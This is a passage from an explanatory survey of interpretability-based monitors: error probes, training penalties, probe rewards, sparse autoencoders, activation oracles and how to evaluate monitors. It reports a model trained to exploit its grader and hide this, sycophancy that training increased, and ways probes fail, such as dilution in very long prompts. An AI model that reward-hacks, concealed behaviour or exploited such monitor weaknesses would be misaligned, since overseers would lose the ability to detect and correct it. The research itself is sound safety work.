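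Even the arithmetic result would be hard to use in practice, because wrong steps are so rare. To catch 95% of them, the classifier must also flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms. On school maths, it would have to flag 80% of the correct steps. Building the graphs also takes so much computing power that Zhao and colleagues offer the method as a research tool rather than a practical monitor.

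It is also unclear whether the classifier detects faulty computation or just steps that are likely to go wrong. The researchers tried building the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being judged. This lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.92 to 0.86, so the finished step did provide extra evidence there, but the AUROC on school maths stayed at 0.70.

The structural signs of an error differed from one kind of problem to another. This table shows the AUROC for every combination of training and test problems:

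| Trained on | Logic | Arithmetic | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| School maths | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Logic and arithmetic have something in common, but training a classifier on either one doesn't transfer well to school maths. A single classifier can learn all three, though it then does somewhat worse on logic. We don't know from this how it would do on a fourth kind of problem.

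The researchers then used the graphs to correct two mistakes. In the first, the model had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the result by 7 when it should have added 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph showed that a feature the researchers associated with multiplication was highly active in the last layer. They reran the model up to the mistake and set this feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

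The second problem was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model treated the minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and correctly answered −41.

These corrections are good evidence that the model uses the two features to choose an operation, but much weaker evidence for a general repair method, because Zhao and colleagues report only these two cases and no success rate. In both cases, the researchers also had to know what the feature did and in which direction to change it. A rule such as "suppress multiplication whenever an error is flagged" would cause new mistakes, since the first problem needs a multiplication one step later.

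### An error signal that doesn't correct errors

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They trained error probes on the hidden state at the end of a model's solution to a maths problem. The AUROC on new problems ranged from 0.72 to 0.96, depending on the model. They then tried to use the signal to make two Qwen2.5 models more accurate:

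| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the error direction, at five strengths | 53% → 47–56% | 60% → 60–64% |
| Write 12 solutions and keep the one the probe rates best | 60% → 62% | 70% → 70% |
| Try again and keep the solution the probe rates best | 60% → 60% | 70% → 70% |
| Replace hidden states with those from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |

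They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", and compare it to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it.

The first row is the most direct test of this. The researchers used the removal formula with α between 0.5 and 8. At α = 8, the formula reverses the part along the error direction and makes it seven times as large. This change made the smaller model worse and the larger one slightly better.

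The second and third methods test whether the probe can detect the better of several solutions, without changing any codes. On the smaller model the probe did poorly, choosing a right answer for 62% of the problems. Taking the most common answer gave 75%, and at least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88%.

The probe's AUROC of 0.96 on that model comes from comparing solutions to different problems, so the probe can score well by detecting which problems are hard. When Yuan and colleagues compared solutions to the same problem, the wrong ones scored only 0.55 standard deviations higher than the right ones. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The comparison used just 18 problems, but such a small gap would explain why the probe was so bad at choosing.

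The last method replaces everything in the hidden state, including information about what the model has already written. When the researchers blended the two solutions' hidden states half and half, the smaller model's accuracy fell to zero. This shows that hidden states from one solution don't work in another, but it gives little evidence about whether the model uses the error signal.

In the same test, subtracting only the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which seems to contradict the claim that every intervention failed. However, all the percentages for this model match a sample of 15 answers, which would mean it went from five right answers to seven. The smaller model didn't improve. So nobody has shown that removing the error direction reliably helps, but these tests are too small and too crude to rule out a causal role for the signal.

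The lamp network shows how an error signal can be accurate but useless for correcting the error. Suppose the lamp is on the left, but sunlight makes the right half brighter and the input is (2, 3). The activation vector is (0, 1, 2.5) and the network wrongly answers "right". The earlier error probe, with weights −1, −1 and 1, gives this vector a score of 1.5, which is a warning. Removing the probe's direction changes the vector to (0.5, 1.5, 2) and lowers the warning score to 0. But the scores for left and right only change from 2.5 and 4.5 to 3 and 5, so the network still answers "right" by the same margin of 2.

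To correct the answer, we would have to know that "left minus right" is the direction to change, and which way to change it. The error probe tells us neither. Both studies can be right because they made different kinds of changes. Zhao and colleagues repaired two mistakes by changing features that helped determine the next operation, and they chose each change to fit the particular mistake. Yuan and colleagues applied the same change to every problem, using a direction that indicated only that something was wrong, and found almost no average gain.

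### Training a network not to rely on a cue

Correcting a running network requires a suitable change for each mistake. During training, it can be enough to know what should not affect the answer. For example, a program that screens job applications may hold information about an applicant's gender, but that information should not affect the applicant's score.

Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, turned this idea into a training method. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, add a reliance penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

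total loss = task loss + λ × average of [∇s(z) · v]²

Here s(z) is the network's score for an answer, and v is the direction of the unwanted concept. The gradient ∇s(z) gives the rate at which the score changes with each activation, so ∇s(z) · v is the rate of change along v. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers also tested other measures of reliance, such as how much the score changes when they delete the part of the activations along v or replace it with the same part from another example.

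Suppose a bird classifier has one activation for the bird's shape and one for water in the background. In the training photographs, both are 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird. The rules "1 × shape + 4 × water" and "5 × shape + 0 × water" give the same score for every photograph, so they have the same task loss. With v = (0, 1), the first rule has a penalty of 16λ and the second has none. Training therefore favours the rule that ignores the water, although the network may still hold information about it.

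The researchers tested this with 2,066 training images in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. The test images showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training gave 51.6%. With the penalty on the last layer, the network reached between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the measure of reliance. With the penalty on a middle layer, it reached about 86% to 94%.

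This is a large improvement, and it comes from changing how the network uses a code. But people knew what this code stood for. They decided that the background shouldn't matter, then found its direction using 64 extra birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Those 128 images contained exactly the information missing from the training set. Penalising a direction without knowing what it stands for could be disastrous, because a direction that predicts the class perfectly might represent the bird itself.

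Penalising the direction that best detected a concept worked less well than penalising a different one. In an experiment with most of the network fixed, penalising the average difference between activations with and without the concept gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while penalising the direction from a logistic regression probe gave about 80%. A probe's weights are chosen to separate two groups, and they don't necessarily match the way activations change when the concept changes.

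In another test, a language model chose which features to suppress. The task was to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where a classifier can rely on the tube that doctors use to treat the condition instead of signs of the condition itself. In the training set, every patient with a collapsed lung had a tube and no other patient did. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the network's activations, and a language model rated 120 of them by how likely they were to be misleading cues.

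Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or beat 56.0%. But each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The language model also worked from descriptions of what the features highlighted, so the codes still had to be read, though by a model instead of a person.

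The penalty can also work when the problem is hard to find in individual training examples. Fel and colleagues studied a stage of training that made language models more likely to give in when a user objected to their answer. A language model judge found signs of this behavior in less than 1% of the examples, and removing suspicious examples barely helped. Penalizing the direction corresponding to the behavior prevented the increase and kept most of the benefits of the training.

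Training against a monitor can weaken it, so developers have to refit and recheck their monitors afterwards.

### Using probes as rewards

Internal codes can also help decide which of a model's outputs to reward in training. The code only has to distinguish good outputs from bad ones, and the model doesn't need to use it. In *Features as Rewards*, another Goodfire team (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to reduce made-up facts in Gemma 3 12B's outputs.

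The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, check the claims in Gemma's long answers. They trained one probe to locate claims and another to estimate whether each claim was made up. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. The researchers computed these scores on a frozen copy of the original Gemma and included them in the reward.

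The complete system produced 58% fewer made-up claims than the original model. Of these 58 percentage points:

- 10 came from the trained model making up fewer claims in the first place.
- 13 came from retracting or correcting made-up claims.
- 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

So most of the reduction depended on running the probes alongside the model. The original Gemma had a reduction of roughly 30% with the probes and inserted corrections but without the extra training.

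The system also left many errors in place. The probes caught 56 of every 100 made-up claims. Of those 56, Gemma corrected about 12, properly retracted about 20 and mishandled the other 24. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any mistakes it made consistently would not show up in the results. The researchers did check some of its judgements by hand.

The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before, so it didn't improve by saying less. Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

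The probes picked up information that was missing from Gemma's own ratings. Prasad and colleagues generated 256 responses to each flagged claim and chose one using either the probes or those ratings. Choosing with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Yuan and colleagues had much less success when they used a probe to choose among solutions. One likely reason is that they trained their probe on a single solution to each of 100 problems, while Prasad and colleagues trained theirs to judge attempts at fixing a claim.

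### Networks with built-in codes

Lee and Vijayan looked for symbols in networks that had already finished training. Developers can instead build a network with a layer of discrete codes. Such a layer has a codebook, which is a list of learned vectors e₁, e₂, and so on. It replaces each activation vector z with the closest vector in the list:

code = the j for which |z − eⱼ| is smallest

Rounding activations to a few fixed values removes most small disturbances but greatly magnifies the few that cross a boundary between values. Suppose a layer rounds each activation to 0 or 4. If noise changes an activation from 0.6 to 1.2, the layer outputs 0 both times. But a change from 1.9 to 2.1 switches the output from 0 to 4.

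If every path to the output goes through the codes, the network has no other source of information about the input. *Codebook Features* (2023) describes a language model trained on sequences from a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. The model had a code for each state. When the researchers switched on another state's code, the model predicted the next items as if the machine were in that state.

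Codes can still go unused if the model can answer from other input. *CALR* (2026) examines a system that turns its reasoning into discrete codes and passes them, along with the question, to a model that writes the answer. The answering model relied on the question alone. Accuracy was about 0.53 with the original codes and hardly changed when the researchers swapped in codes from another problem or used the same codes for every problem. It was 0.52 with random codes and 0.51 with none.

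A similar system did need its continuous vectors, but the vectors from one problem could replace those from another. An experiment that only deleted the vectors could have made it seem that they contained reasoning about the problem.

Recent results on robustness are mixed. In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) tested a network that identifies six types of radio signal. Their version with built-in codes, which represents each signal as 64 choices from a codebook of 128, was right 99.47% of the time on normal signals, compared with 100% for the ordinary network. Under a strong attack, the version with codes was right about 90% of the time, compared with about 33% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network did slightly better against very weak attacks.

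The researchers also tried cleaning up the signals before an ordinary network classified them. A cleaner with discrete codes kept accuracy above 95% for small and medium disturbances. Accuracy fell to 54% under the strong attack with a similar cleaner that used continuous activations. This suggests that the discrete codes themselves help, not just the compression.

In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) found no such benefit for chest X-rays. They kept four existing networks fixed and trained small classifiers on top, some with a codebook of 128 vectors. They disturbed the test images with noise, changes in brightness and contrast, and two kinds of attack. The table shows AUROCs for detecting 14 diseases, on clean images and averaged over the strongest disturbances.

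| Network | Without codes | With codes | Trained on disturbed images, no codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.62 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.59 → 0.51 | 0.63 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 → 0.60 | 0.64 → 0.58 | 0.62 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.68 |

On all four networks, the classifiers with codes lost more performance than those without when the images were disturbed. On CheXWorld, the classifier with codes still did better on disturbed images, but only because it did so much better on undisturbed ones. Training on disturbed images was more dependable than using codes, although the test used the same types of disturbance as the training.

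Differences in how the two studies used and trained the codes could explain much of the contrast. The radio classifier received only the codes, while the X-ray classifiers added the codes back to the original continuous activations, so a disturbance could bypass the codebook. Mansur and colleagues also kept the underlying X-ray networks fixed, whereas the radio network learned its codes together with the layers before them.

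The radio result has its own weakness, because both of its attacks use gradients to find the most damaging change to the input. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) points out that choosing the nearest code has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, since a tiny change usually leaves the choice the same. An attack therefore gets no useful gradient from this step unless the tester replaces it with a smooth approximation, and a poor approximation makes the network look more robust than it is. The two attacks on the X-ray classifiers avoid this problem because they need only the network's outputs.

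## Do codes that people can read work better?

When researchers corrected mistakes in a running model, they had to know roughly what a feature did. Readable codes might also be better for catching mistakes. A probe that uses a few recognisable features, such as "violence" or "secrecy", seems less likely to pick up an accidental cue than one that uses thousands of raw activations. Since 2025, several groups have compared the two kinds of probe on the same tasks, mostly using sparse autoencoders for the readable codes.

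### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one fixed direction for each feature, and adds up the directions of the active features to get an approximation of the original vector, written â:

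f = σ(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

Here σ sets low values to zero, and the W's and b's are the autoencoder's weights. Training looks for weights that minimise

|a − â|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, rewards sparsity. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 features, with an average of 114 active at a time. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common.

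Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.5, it could rewrite the vector (2.6, 4.3) in these two ways:

| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × first, 4.3 × second | (2.6, 4.3) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 × third | (3, 4) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The second way has a lower loss, so training favours it. But the lowest-loss way to rewrite (3.4, 3.7) is also 5 × the third feature. A probe on the features therefore can't distinguish the two vectors, although a probe on the raw activations easily can.

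Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) therefore call circuits built from such features "targeted approximations of the original model" in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They prefer to read a network's codes directly from its weights, and have done so for several small networks that compute logical formulas.

### Readable features against raw activations

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on Gemma 2 9B's raw activations. They also trained classifiers on the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples.

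With enough methods, one will look good on the test data by luck. The researchers therefore used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with the feature probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on the test data. The feature probes scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as options slightly lowered the average test score.

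Kantamneni and colleagues found that readable features gave no meaningful advantage when there were few training examples, when the numbers of "yes" and "no" examples were very unequal, or when some labels were deliberately flipped. They had expected the features to be most useful when the training data were poor in these ways.

One apparent success of feature probes depended on a weak baseline. Feature probes that read only the last token beat the raw-activation probes on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the researchers used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when they also let the raw-activation probes read the whole text, through an attention probe.

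The feature probes also transferred worse. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the autoencoder had a feature that a language model described as "mentions of living rooms". The feature scored an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The description was reasonable for the English examples, but it didn't indicate that the feature would miss the phrase in French.

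Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the same weakness in 2025 on a task closer to real monitoring. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on different collections of requests and new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes on about 20 features did very well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on the new ones.

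Smith and colleagues tested whether the autoencoder was discarding something useful by training a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original vector. The probe's performance fell by only about 0.002 on new requests of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only on familiar requests would hardly have noticed the loss.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have missed some of the relevant ones. The autoencoder may also represent accidental cues as cleanly as relevant concepts. For example, a feature for question marks is easy to read but isn't necessarily a good sign of harmless intent. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing these results and other groups' disappointing ones.

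Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that such experiments don't test how well an autoencoder finds readable concepts. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not help, because classifiers that depend on only a few concepts may not generalise better. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding to exclude particular features.

In most of these tests, a statistical procedure selected the features, just as it would have selected unlabelled codes, and nobody read them before the probe used them. The results therefore show that rewriting activations in a readable form doesn't make a detector more accurate. The Alice and Bob experiments support this conclusion, because counting new features worked about as well as measuring distances between raw activations.

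Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version that relied on reading the features. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance and dropped those that looked like accidental cues. On two tasks with changed inputs, this raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, recovering only a small part of what the probes had lost.

In one case, a single feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences clearly beat the raw-activation probe. The feature often disagreed with the labels in a standard grammar collection, so the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences. Their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the feature was much more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels, probably because the autoencoder had learned the feature without seeing the labels, so their errors couldn't affect it. A code that people couldn't read would have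 had the same advantage if it had been learned this way.

### Turning activations into sentences

All these comparisons started with a property that people had already chosen and labelled, which suits probes, but someone investigating a strange answer may not know what to look for. Some newer methods use a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers insert the recorded activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

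- questions about instructions that the examined model had received
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- requests to reproduce the words just before or after the activations

One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In three of four such investigations, oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind. They also made many wrong guesses and did not indicate how confident they were.

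An oracle's training requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two language models together. One receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector:

activation → description → reconstructed activation

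Training rewards the writer when the reconstruction is close to the original, whether or not the description makes sense. In early runs without suitable preparation, some writers produced garbled text that still gave better and better reconstructions. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the writer for drifting too far from its original style. The finished systems accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was evidently in the descriptions' ordinary meaning, not in a hidden code.

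The best evidence for readable codes comes from an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. AI agents had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with natural language descriptions could do this without access to the model's training data. Features from a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual habits like the chocolate but not the idea that connected them.

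Sentences have no such advantage for detecting a property chosen in advance. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) considerably improved the training of oracles, but the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes, even after extra training on specific detection tasks. Generating sentences also takes more computation. A linear probe needs one multiplication per activation, while a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider the autoencoder impractical to run on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

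### Does the translator already know the answer?

A fluent description may come from the translator's own knowledge rather than from the activations. Suppose the examined model has processed the name "Maria Silva" and someone asks the translator where she comes from. The translator could recover the name from the activations and guess her origin from it, without using anything the examined model encodes about where she comes from.

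Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on several methods that preceded activation oracles. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a trained translator for Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time, as was the same language model when it received only the text and no activations.

They then taught the examined model facts about invented people, which the translator had never seen. In one version, each person's details fitted the name. In another, the researchers shuffled the details, and in a third, they made up the names and the details entirely. This is how often the answer about a person's country was right:

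| Facts taught to the examined model | Translator with activations | Language model with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Details fit the name | 72% | 36% |
| Details shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Names and details made up | 0% | 0% |

The translator did well only when it could have guessed the answer from the name. Its lead in the first row may be partly due to its shorter answers, since the test counted only the first 20 tokens. The researchers also reversed the experiment, teaching the made-up facts to the translator instead of the examined model. A faithful translator should then have scored zero, because the activations came from a model that didn't know the facts. It gave the "right" answer 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the type of fact. These answers must have come from the translator itself, though some may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most about ten possible answers.

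Newer translators do somewhat better. On a similar test with shuffled details, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for open models without the training. So at least some information came from the activations.

Other tests still show that oracles rely heavily on nearby words. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a model maths problems with or without a necessary piece of information, then collected fragments of its reasoning that didn't reveal which version it had seen. Each pair of fragments had identical wording, but the model's state should have differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of 54 cases. In a small test of whether a user's opinion had swayed the model, the oracle's AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.77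 for a probe on raw activations. The probe's figure is probably too high because the researchers scored it on its own training examples.

A similar question arises in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5. The description writer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned from the same training documents about flawed grading. It sometimes named the fictional study in those documents. This helped the auditors, who wanted to know what the model had learned, but it is weaker evidence that the model was thinking about the study at that moment.

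Good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same as reconstruction improved. On average, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was not reliable enough to check individual claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about the activation's role in producing the answer, which takes a causal intervention to test.

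Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a few experiments. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but given a hint that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a written description of the model's activations, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model used, at least in this artificial case.

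Users can also filter out some of the false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met the threshold. Repetition wouldn't remove an error that the translator makes consistently, such as always guessing a person's country from their name.

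Researchers are also trying to reduce false claims in training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, slowed the growth of false claims by rewarding descriptions that fit a range of possible activations instead of a single reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims. They also found that descriptions improved on all their tests early in training, but that long training could make them worse for some kinds of audit.

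### What reading adds besides detection

Reading a code can **expose an accidental cue before anyone relies on it**. While preparing their test of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected the data, and they doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. Readable features therefore contributed to their probe's near-perfect score on new requests.

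Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a collection of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They first noticed it through a sparse feature, but could also have found it with an ordinary probe, by checking where the probe's score was highest across 2.8 million tokens of other text. Someone has to work out what the code responds to and recognise that it is irrelevant, but they can do this without a readable feature. If a code stays unlabelled, its users can't spot the fault this way and have to wait for the code to fail on a suitable test.

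Reading a code can also suggest how to fix a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the prompt contained any obvious hint of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. An unlabelled code could have flagged these conversations as unusual, but it would not have shown them where to look for the cause.

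Marks and his colleagues made a more direct repair to a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features that people judged to be about gender, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. The reliance penalty described earlier needed similar examples to find the direction for a bird's background. Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words also worked well in this case, so the advantage may matter only for cues that are harder to find in the text.

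Readable reasons also matter for accountability. If a program rejects someone's job application, she can dispute a claim that she lacks a qualification, but she can do very little with the information that her application produced an unusual activation pattern. An organisation can still be accountable for an unlabelled monitor by showing how often the monitor is wrong and letting a person review its decisions, but this doesn't give her a reason she can challenge. A readable reason helps only if it is true, and current descriptions contain false claims, so they are unsafe as the sole grounds for a decision.

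Finally, people may **learn from a network** whose skill exceeds their own. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. They searched its activations for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse alternatives. They kept those that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that another network could learn from example positions.

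Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves, and attempted new positions. All four improved, but practice may explain part of the improvement, and four players are too few to show how large the benefit is.

The grandmasters learned the ideas from positions and moves, without agreed names for them. An unlabelled code can therefore help people learn if someone uses it to choose good examples, though the learners still have to work out what the examples have in common. The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn this way, because the researchers had already removed the ideas that the other network couldn't learn.

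## What evidence would justify relying on such a monitor?

People who can't read a monitor's codes have to judge it by its results. Most results so far are AUROCs, usually from test sets where bad cases were common. In real use, bad cases may be very rare, and then most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms even if its AUROC is excellent.

### When bad cases are rare

Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. This is what happens in a million cases:

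| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only about one in 112 flags is correct. A person who spent a minute on each flag would need 168 hours to find the 90 bad cases. Yet if the scores for bad and harmless cases follow bell curves of the same width, this monitor's AUROC is about 0.995, higher than that of most error probes.

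AUROC also gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Imagine two monitors:

- The first gives 95% of the bad cases higher scores than every harmless case, and the other 5% lower scores than every harmless case.
- The second gives every bad case a higher score than 95% of the harmless cases, but a lower score than the remaining 5%.

Both monitors have an AUROC of 0.95. In the million cases above, the first can catch 95 bad cases with no false alarms, while the second has to flag about 50,000 harmless cases before it catches a bad one.

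Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a different measure in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* to test monitors for requests about biological weapons. They averaged the share of bad cases caught over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. On this measure, the first imaginary monitor scores 0.95 and the second about 0.15.

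### What a test without misses proves

A monitor that catches every bad case in a test may still miss some later. If it misses a share p of bad cases, its chance of catching all n bad cases in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a test with no misses shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 3/n.

| Bad cases in the test, all caught | The miss rate could still be |
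|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 1 case in 10,000 is bad, collecting 3,000 bad cases takes about 30 million ordinary ones. Researchers usually write or generate bad cases instead, and the bound then covers only cases like those. The bound also holds only if the cases are independent. Testing 3,000 rewordings of 30 requests may provide little more evidence about new requests than testing the 30 alone.

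### From held-out accuracy to live use

The evidence for a monitor can be put in rough order, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Accuracy on held-out examples.** This rules out memorisation, but a spurious code can pass.
2. **A gain over monitors that read only the text, at equal cost.** This shows that looking inside the network is worth the trouble.
3. **Performance on new kinds of input that the researchers chose in advance.** If they choose after seeing the results, they can leave out the failures.
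4. **Error rates at the threshold the monitor will use.** Someone has to fix the threshold before the test, and report misses and false alarms separately.
5. **Results in operation.** Only live use includes the inputs that nobody thought of.

Stronger evidence doesn't replace the weaker kinds. For example, a system could run well for months even if its probe adds nothing to its other checks.

Cost matters in the second comparison because a large language model that reads the text is often the more accurate monitor, but running it on everything is expensive. Cunningham, Peng and their co-authors compared probes with text classifiers of several sizes. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole text did worse than even the smallest classifier. A better one kept a running average in which recent tokens count most, and used its highest value. It performed between a classifier that adds about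 2% to the main model's computation and one that adds 9%, while the probe itself adds roughly 0.1%. (These costs are partly illustrative, because the real ones are confidential.)

A fair comparison also tests both monitors under the same conditions. Researchers who test text monitors normally remove passages that openly state the behaviour the monitor should detect. When Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2026) did the same in tests of probes, the probes' AUROC fell by 10 to 30 points.

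The comparison may also give different results for newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found similar trends in its own testing, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. If models write down less of what they are doing, text monitors will get worse and probes might add more. That is a reason to repeat the comparison, but not to assume that probes will do better, since a probe may depend on the same text.

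### Google's probes and the million-token prompt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained them on short prompts and tested them on several new kinds of input, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens in which a harmful request appeared beside or between large amounts of ordinary code.

The simplest probe, which averages the scores of all tokens, missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts because the harmless tokens diluted the scores of the harmful ones. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any average above 0. In a 500-token prompt, the average is 1.2, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same request leaves the average near −1, so the probe misses it.

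Attention probes have a similar problem because the weights they give tokens must add up to one. If each harmful token gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request gets 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 4% in the long one.

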